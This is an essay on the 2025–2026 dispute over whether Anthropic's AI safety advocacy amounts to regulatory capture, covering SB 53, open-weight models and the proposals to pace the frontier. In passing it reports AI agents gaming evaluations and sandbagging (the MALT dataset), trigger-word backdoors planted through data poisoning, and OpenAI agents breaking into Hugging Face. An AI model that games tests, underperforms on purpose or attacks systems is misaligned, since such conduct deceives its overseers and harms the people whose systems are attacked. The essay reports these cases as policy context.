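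An independent community group then formed a consortium, with the approval of the state agency that was supposed to assemble one. The group includes researchers from seven California universities. CalCompute used a crowdfunding site to ask for $3,700 for AI tools to help write the report and $10,000 to rent computing power for research. At $2 an hour per chip, $10,000 buys 5,000 chip-hours, while training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million.

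California's Government Operations Agency revived the CalCompute plan on November 16, 2026. In a report on AI safety, it recommended a publicly owned cluster that independent researchers could use to test advanced models and look for security risks. Developers would fund it through a surcharge on the fees they pay to outside evaluators. CalCompute shows that the sponsors of SB 53 wanted more people to be able to do AI research, but it still doesn't exist, and the legislature would have to approve the agency's plan.

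### Open research and open weights

Safety groups also publish work that anyone can use. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of transcripts in which AI agents behave in ways that undermine tests. Some agents exploit flaws in the scoring, and others deliberately perform below their ability. Simple monitoring programs were fairly good at catching this behavior. METR published the data so that others could try their own methods.

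Anthropic publishes research too. That same month it showed that slipping about 250 documents into the training data was enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular trigger word, regardless of the models' size. The finding is useful to any developer that trains on text from the internet, including Anthropic's competitors that release open models.

These examples rebut the idea that safety researchers want to keep knowledge about AI to themselves. They don't refute LeCun's charge, because a business can't replace Claude with a dataset of transcripts. Anthropic could publish all its safety papers and still profit from a rule that kept rival models off the market.

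Restricting open weights would also damage open research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research." Scientists can modify an open model and examine its parameters, which they usually can't do with a closed one. A public cluster like CalCompute would be much less useful if researchers had no strong models to run on it.

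Some safety researchers have therefore tried to make open models less dangerous. The best-known such work from 2025 is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a nonprofit that develops open models), the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations. They removed material on dangerous subjects from a model's initial training text. Ordinary safety training comes later and teaches a model to withhold material it has already learned, which is why further training can undo it so easily. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it the subject from scratch. The researchers concluded that filtering produces safeguards that resist tampering.

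Filtering training data can make misuse harder but can't prevent it, because an attacker who has the missing documents can train the model on them or paste them into a request. It also works better against biological weapons than against hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without doing much harm to a coding assistant, but the skills needed to break software overlap heavily with those needed to fix it. Still, people who wanted to end open releases would have little reason to do this work, since its purpose is to let developers publish weights more safely.

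### Amodei's position in July 2026

Amodei answered the charge at length in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. Parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, partly because officials believed that Chinese developers had trained them on the outputs of American models. Officials in the same administration had accused Anthropic of trying to suppress competition.

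Seventy-seven organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter defending open-weight models on July 24, according to PPC Land. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, but Anthropic did not. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Sacks and others took Anthropic's absence as a sign that the company was using safety to protect its business.

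Three days after the letter, Amodei wrote in an Anthropic post that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He admitted that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

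Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips going to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed." The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether a model might act against its developers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

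He agreed with the letter that open models strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI favors defenders. He argued that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

His post is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of LeCun's charge, since a company that wanted to eliminate open competitors could have supported the restrictions under discussion in Washington. But a company can oppose a ban on Chinese models and still want tests that open models would struggle to pass. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favor large AI companies without stopping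 sophisticated attackers.

### Could an open model pass the test?

A test can treat open and closed models alike and still give them different results. This could happen if a government tested whether people could use a model to make a biological weapon, and the testers removed any safeguard that a user could remove.

| Model | Can users remove its safeguards? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, without the dangerous knowledge | No | Pass |
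| Open, without the dangerous knowledge | Yes, but it makes no difference | Pass |
| Closed, with the dangerous knowledge | Not easily | Pass, if the safeguards work |
| Open, with the dangerous knowledge | Yes | Fail |

The last two models might have identical parameters, but only the closed one could go on sale. Its developer would gain from the rule, as LeCun predicted. Unlike the truck limits in Texas and Louisiana, though, this difference has a safety reason, because the open model would put the public in more danger.

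An open developer could pass the test by filtering its training data, but only if it knew about the test before training began. If it found the dangerous knowledge in a finished model, it might have to train a new one from scratch, which would cost more than $100 million for a model at SB 53's compute threshold. It could instead offer the model only through its own servers, but then it would no longer be an open developer. A fair rule would therefore require its standards to be published well in advance. It would also exempt models far below the dangerous level, as Amodei proposed.

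Hacking would be the hardest part of the test for open models. If every model that is good enough at programming is also good at breaking into computers, filtering won't help much, and a strict limit could eventually block the most useful open models. Amodei wrote that tests should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

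Sacks objected to testing itself. Fortune reported that in August 2026 he wrote that a regulatory agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same rules. Queues would be hardest on developers that can't afford to wait, while an established company could keep selling its current model. Amodei's plan also depends on China, since an American test can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that anyone can download. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped that China would cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without that cooperation, American developers of open models could face a test that their Chinese rivals avoid.

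Amodei's post didn't say how capable a model must be before it needs testing, or who would do the testing. A high threshold would exempt almost every open model from testing, while a low one could give Anthropic much of the protection from competition that Amodei said he didn't want.

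## Whether the replies persuaded anyone

The accusers' two biggest defeats of 2025 came before Sacks posted his accusation, so the October replies can't explain them. The Senate removed the moratorium in July, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September.

The clearest evidence of persuasion is a critic saying that they changed their mind and why. A vote or a softer tone is weaker evidence, because people also respond to elections, their own interests and events, and there were many events involving AI in 2026.

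### Sacks and Amodei, from October 2025 to August 2026

Sacks did not engage with the first replies. When Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Sacks disputed a Bloomberg report that his criticism had fueled federal scrutiny of Anthropic, pointing out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

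He backed down most in March 2026, when he conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. He kept using the word "capture" and gave no sign that any reply had persuaded him.

The two men argued more directly in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumor on Sacks's podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the world's only private company. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense." Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

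In his long post, Amodei argued that the effect of regulation depends on what a rule contains. As Fortune reported, he thought Silicon Valley libertarians saw all regulation as capture while people outside that circle saw it as a limit on corporate power, and he considered both views too simple. He listed the exemptions for smaller companies that Anthropic had supported. He also conceded to his critics that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, and wrote that open models only partly solve this, since they need computing power too.

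Sacks replied that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute," whereas his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize." This describes the quarrel more fairly than "fear-mongering" because it credits Amodei with a belief. But Sacks didn't answer the point about exemptions, and instead discussed the delays a testing agency would cause.

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided with Amodei. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He granted that big chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, but argued that the public is better off with food safety rules. The comparison understates one risk of AI regulation. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing even two or three challengers would matter much more than losing a few restaurants.

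### The proposal to "pace the frontier"

A month later, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, which looked much more like what Sacks had accused him of wanting.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

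Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of other frontier companies.
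2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

The second step raises an antitrust problem, because the law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) quotes him as writing that it would help if the government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions." He was asking for less than a suspension of the law, though competitors might need an exemption to make any firm promise to slow down.

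We can infer very little about a lab's motive from its request for an agreement to slow down. Suppose two labs evenly split a market worth $100 billion a year. If one slows down alone and loses 20 percent of the market to the other, its revenue falls from $50 billion to $30 billion. If both slow down together, each can keep its $50 billion. A lab that fears catastrophe wants the agreement because it can then be cautious without losing revenue to its rival, and a cynical lab wants it because both can then spend less on research without losing customers to each other.

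Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage," a phrase that fits the accusation against him. Whether the leading companies would keep that advantage depends on the companies outside the agreement. Suppose those companies are four months behind and keep working at full speed while the leaders drop to half speed. After eight months, the leaders have made four months' worth of progress and the followers eight, so the lead is gone. A voluntary slowdown by the leaders would therefore help their rivals, but one that the government also imposed on the followers would preserve the lead, which could reasonably worry anyone who shares Sacks's suspicions.

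Sacks answered within about a day. He had left his role as AI czar in March but chaired the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies they were the frontier and should go ahead if they wanted to pace it. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust relief "so you can form a cartel," and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue the makers of defective products. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

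Sacks's advice was a milder form of Keith Rabois's "then shut down," and it has the same weakness, since a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful one. The advice also overlooks that if Anthropic and OpenAI did "agree not to build it," they would be making the sort of agreement between competitors that worries antitrust lawyers.

He preferred product liability, which lets courts punish a careless company without making every startup hire auditors first. But liability works best when victims can trace the harm to a product and the company can afford to pay. Amodei worried about damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually worse, which a lawsuit might not be able to repair.

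Sacks also attacked the plan's evaluators, writing that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." A government could address this by choosing the evaluators itself, but that would require the sort of agency he opposed. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic."

On September 29, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that both Sacks and Amodei could endorse. Trump called it "morally binding." The accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated it as a success, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety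 thanks to Trump. Amodei called it only "a start."

So Sacks was willing to praise outside evaluation as long as no law required it. In October he went slightly further, writing that some ideas in Anthropic's draft federal bill might be reasonable for true frontier companies. He may have held this view all along, since Mowshowitz had reported him praising SB 53 a year earlier.

### What Krishnan and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded

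The most productive conversation was in the first week, between White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It had an unfriendly start. Nolan reported that Krishnan described an "AI safety industrial complex" whose members were angry at losing influence, and accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" national rules through California.

Krishnan also made a more careful argument, which *AI #138 Part 2* reproduces. He wrote that safety organizations employed smart people, including many of his friends, who did good technical work. But he thought they were too alike and too sure of themselves, which tainted their work. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of AI catastrophe below 10 percent, and how often they talked to people who use or sell AI in ordinary life. He wrote that it was hard to trust policy work when an ideology lay behind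 it.

He also imagined someone in 1997 studying whether Google's search method would help people make biological weapons, and someone in the 1980s treating the steady improvement of computer chips as a path to doom. Either might have stopped a valuable technology and left it to America's adversaries. He asked how today's safety groups could be sure they weren't making the same mistake.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Sacks's post had "irked" him, but that some of Krishnan's points hit home:

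| Complaint | Ó hÉigeartaigh's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety groups fixate on the most alarming forecasts | Parts of the field had at times relied too much on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom |
| Forecasters come from too narrow a group | Probably true |
| Safety groups should engage with people who see AI as a normal technology | Agreed, and he had cited two of them in his last two papers |
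| The movement has lobbied for its views | True, and it had influenced the Biden administration, some would say too much |
| The movement is too hostile to open models | Partly sympathetic |
| Safety advocates are bitter about losing power | Rejected, because what they fear is that humanity will lose control of AI or die |
| The dispute is between left and right | Rejected, because the real division is over how far AI will go |

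On the last point, he described two possible worlds. In one, AI remains a normal technology for the foreseeable future, and the government should focus on spreading its use and competing with China. In the other, AI transforms society within about ten years. He thought the country could prepare for the second world without doing much harm in the first. This is a useful way to look for agreement, because Krishnan would only have to accept that the second world is possible. Krishnan had partly accepted this when he wrote that "multiple timelines" were possible, "with huge error bars."

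Mowshowitz conceded less. He called the 10 percent figure "exceptionally low" and asked why anyone below it would want to work at a safety organization. The survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that Krishnan had the stronger argument here. Depending on the question, between 49 and 62 percent of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of a terrible outcome below 10 percent. An organization with no such people on its staff would be unusual in the field it studies. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent might also have good reason to work on reducing it.

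Mowshowitz had a better answer to the thought experiment. He wrote that almost nobody raised such alarms about search engines or computer chips, while many people, including him in the 2000s, had worried about AI long before it worked. This difference makes the comparison with Google much less natural, though it doesn't prove the alarm correct.

Most of the concessions came from the AI safety side. Krishnan allowed that safety groups did good technical work but kept his charge of ideology. The clearest record of persuasion from October 2025 is from Ó hÉigeartaigh, a defender of AI safety who granted several criticisms of his own side and found merit in what a White House official had written. He conceded nothing about sincerity, on which he thought Sacks was simply wrong.

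Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that the two camps should strike a deal even if neither convinced the other, since both expected AI to be powerful and feared clumsy populist rules. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that the administration would offer real regulation in exchange for preemption, or enforce it afterwards. He also wondered who would have the authority to make such a deal.

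### What lawmakers did next

White House policy moved further towards the accusers' position in the two months after the replies. Republican leaders in Congress tried and failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. One of its stated reasons, also Palihapitiya's argument, was that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups.

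Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, but there is little sign that Anthropic's defenders had persuaded her. Her stated objection to the original bill was that it was vague, and the later amendments added a revenue threshold that suited both Amodei and the investors who had complained about burdens on startups.

In May 2026, the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which required audits by outside firms in addition to the transparency duties found in the California and New York laws. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Technology trade groups, including the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it.

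The vote was unanimous, so no Republican in the chamber voted against the bill, seven months after a prominent Republican official had described such laws as a racket. This doesn't show that they had read Clark's or Amodei's replies and found them convincing. Hashim attributed the result to opponents of regulation, who had spent a year blocking federal rules and so left the states free to write stronger ones. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the bill, said that each new state law gave safety advocates more leverage in Washington.

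The endorsements can support either side. Hashim took them as a sign that the companies did not expect the law to be a heavy burden. A reader of Salop and Scheffman would notice that large companies were supporting a duty they could easily afford. However, SB 315 covers only the very largest developers, so the companies that endorsed it would bear the cost themselves.

One opponent changed position, at least formally. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the industry's super PAC Leading the Future, expressed support for SB 315 after it had passed. An OpenAI researcher called this "a possible sign of improvement," but the group gave up little by supporting the bill once the vote was over.

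Administration officials disagreed about regulation. According to Transformer, Sacks wanted little or none, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, favored letting companies voluntarily show the government new models before release. Hegseth was more likely responding to a more capable model than persuaded by Anthropic, since the controls would have applied to Anthropic's own product.

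U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte was open to mandatory transparency in exchange for limits on state laws, a bargain close to the one Leicht had wanted. Hashim thought that offer was already too small because of what Illinois had done.

### Commentators on the left and the right

In October 2025, Hoffman defended the character of some AI companies. He said Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI safely, and contrasted them with labs that released "bots that sometimes go full-fascist." His firm's stake in Anthropic made him easy to criticize, and his post gave skeptics no new facts. Reed Albergotti, who had no such stake, was more credible when he judged Clark and Amodei sincere.

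A year later the accusation had spread well beyond Sacks's circle. Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, argued it at greatest length in The Alpena News. He opened with the Civil Aeronautics Board, as Stigler had in 1971, and argued that Amodei wanted Washington "in the room" because a private agreement to slow down would break antitrust law. He also noted that the essay did not mention product liability. He wrote that large companies easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, but that liability would cost Anthropic more because it grows with the harm a product can do.

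That is a sound use of the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Erickson then misapplied it. He warned that if federal approval depended on a model's size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. A size threshold normally exempts startups.

Erickson also treated Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as suspicious. Coxon had worked there for at most four months. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's post, which drew 165 million views. The first three accounts to amplify the post belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund that directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Coxon had once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. In a sample of 3,500 accounts that shared the post, 76 percent were foreign.

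These details suggest that Coxon planned the announcement and had sympathetic friends, but not that he lied. Newspapers often get advance notice of an exclusive, and X has users all over the world. Erickson's theory also requires Anthropic's investors to have promoted an attack on Anthropic shortly before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. They might have done that if they expected to gain more from regulation than they lost from the attack, but a simpler explanation is that they, too, are afraid of AI.

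Writers on the left had similar suspicions. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump "a fool" for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. The New Republic ran the article under the label "Regulatory capture." In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

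Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was a less expected supporter of a limited exemption. Months before Amodei's essay, he had asked federal antitrust agencies to let OpenAI and Anthropic work together on safety evaluations without legal risk. An exemption could let companies share test results without letting them agree on how fast to improve their products, which is much harder to defend.

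Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, wrote the most useful of the left-wing critiques. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a shorter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO," the company's sale of shares to the public.

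Karpf also found a flaw in the comparison between METR's evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them. The flaw is serious when the comparison is applied to Anthropic's voluntary commitment, and less so for the legal requirement that Amodei wanted to come after it.

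Karpf thought the industry could not restrain itself and needed a government with real penalties, while Erickson feared the agency that would impose them. Brian Merchant took a position closer to Karpf's when he objected to Anthropic's draft bill in October on the grounds that companies should not write their own laws. These critics on the left used "capture" to mean rules that would be too easy on Anthropic, whereas Sacks had meant rules that would be too hard on everyone else.

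The argument came to depend less and less on whether Amodei was sincere. Scott Alexander was still defending Amodei's sincerity at length in 2026, but a writer like Karpf could accept that entire defense and still not want Amodei in charge. *We Must Pace the Frontier* did little to persuade such critics, because its author was proposing the rules for an industry that his own company led.

### Safety advocates and Anthropic

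Safety advocates had never agreed about Anthropic. *AI #138 Part 2* records that in October 2025, Holly Elmore of the protest group PauseAI told every employee of a leading AI company to quit. Mowshowitz called that view "highly reasonable" but thought working at Anthropic was defensible, and said that doing alignment research there "seems fine to me." He thought people in jobs unrelated to safety should leave any other lab that was trying to build superintelligence.

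The company lost much of this goodwill when its draft bill leaked. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a lab long known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

On November 18, 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported the statement's main complaint, that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in some circumstances. The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000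 signatures within a week.

Because the signers were such a mixed group, we can't infer from the statement what any one of them thought of Anthropic's motives. They made the same complaint that Liron Shapira had made in 2025, that people at Anthropic describe a danger and then help to create it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety groups serve as Anthropic's lobbyists, because lobbyists don't usually call a company unsafe just before it sells shares. But it also damages Anthropic's main defense, because the company had asked the public to judge it by its conduct, and many people who shared its fears had now criticized that conduct.

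Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) twelve days later. He proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He argued that responsible companies can raise standards in the rest of the industry, because job candidates and customers reward good practices. He admitted that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the race.

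The speed limits address the statement's main complaint, though Amodei may have planned them before it appeared. Terry's National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### The public's view of company motives

Baker had blamed Amodei for turning Americans against AI. Amodei answered in August that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust," which advertising could not fix. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

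The liability polls discussed in *AI #138 Part 2* are consistent with that diagnosis but don't prove it. Support for liability was weakest among people who had not voted, and Americans had little trust in their government to regulate AI. Someone who wants to be able to sue AI companies probably doesn't trust them very much, but may believe the companies exaggerate the danger, believe they hide it, or have no opinion about their warnings.

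A direct test of the replies would divide people at random into three groups. The first would read only a description of SB 53, the second would also read Sacks's accusation, and the third would read both, followed by Amodei's answer. If support for SB 53 was lower in the second group than in the first, but higher again in the third, the answer would have persuaded people. Polls on liability can't show this, because they don't separate people who heard the arguments from people who didn't.

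### The break-in at Hugging Face

Few prominent critics of Anthropic softened in the nine months after October 2025. Much more changed in the weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. In September, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) described a week of headlines about another attack by OpenAI agents, Iran's use of Claude to target American warships and a possible attempt to make biological weapons with Anthropic's models.

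Musk's position changed most visibly. He had endorsed Sacks's attack on Hoffman in October 2025, but in September 2026 he responded favorably to Amodei's essay, as did Altman. The Alpena News reported that within a day Altman committed OpenAI to the same kind of outside evaluators. But Musk had given money to AI safety research as early as 2015, so he did not need Amodei to convince him of the danger. Musk and Altman also ran companies that might benefit from a joint slowdown.

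Amodei had been asking for tougher rules before the break-in. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The warnings may have helped people make sense of the attack, but the attack itself probably did more to change minds, because it was new and the same arguments had been available since 2025.

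Trump's behavior fits this order of events. Basu presented the September accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation." Like Sacks's objection to a testing agency, Trump's condition concerned China, and it did not depend on whether Anthropic meant what it said.
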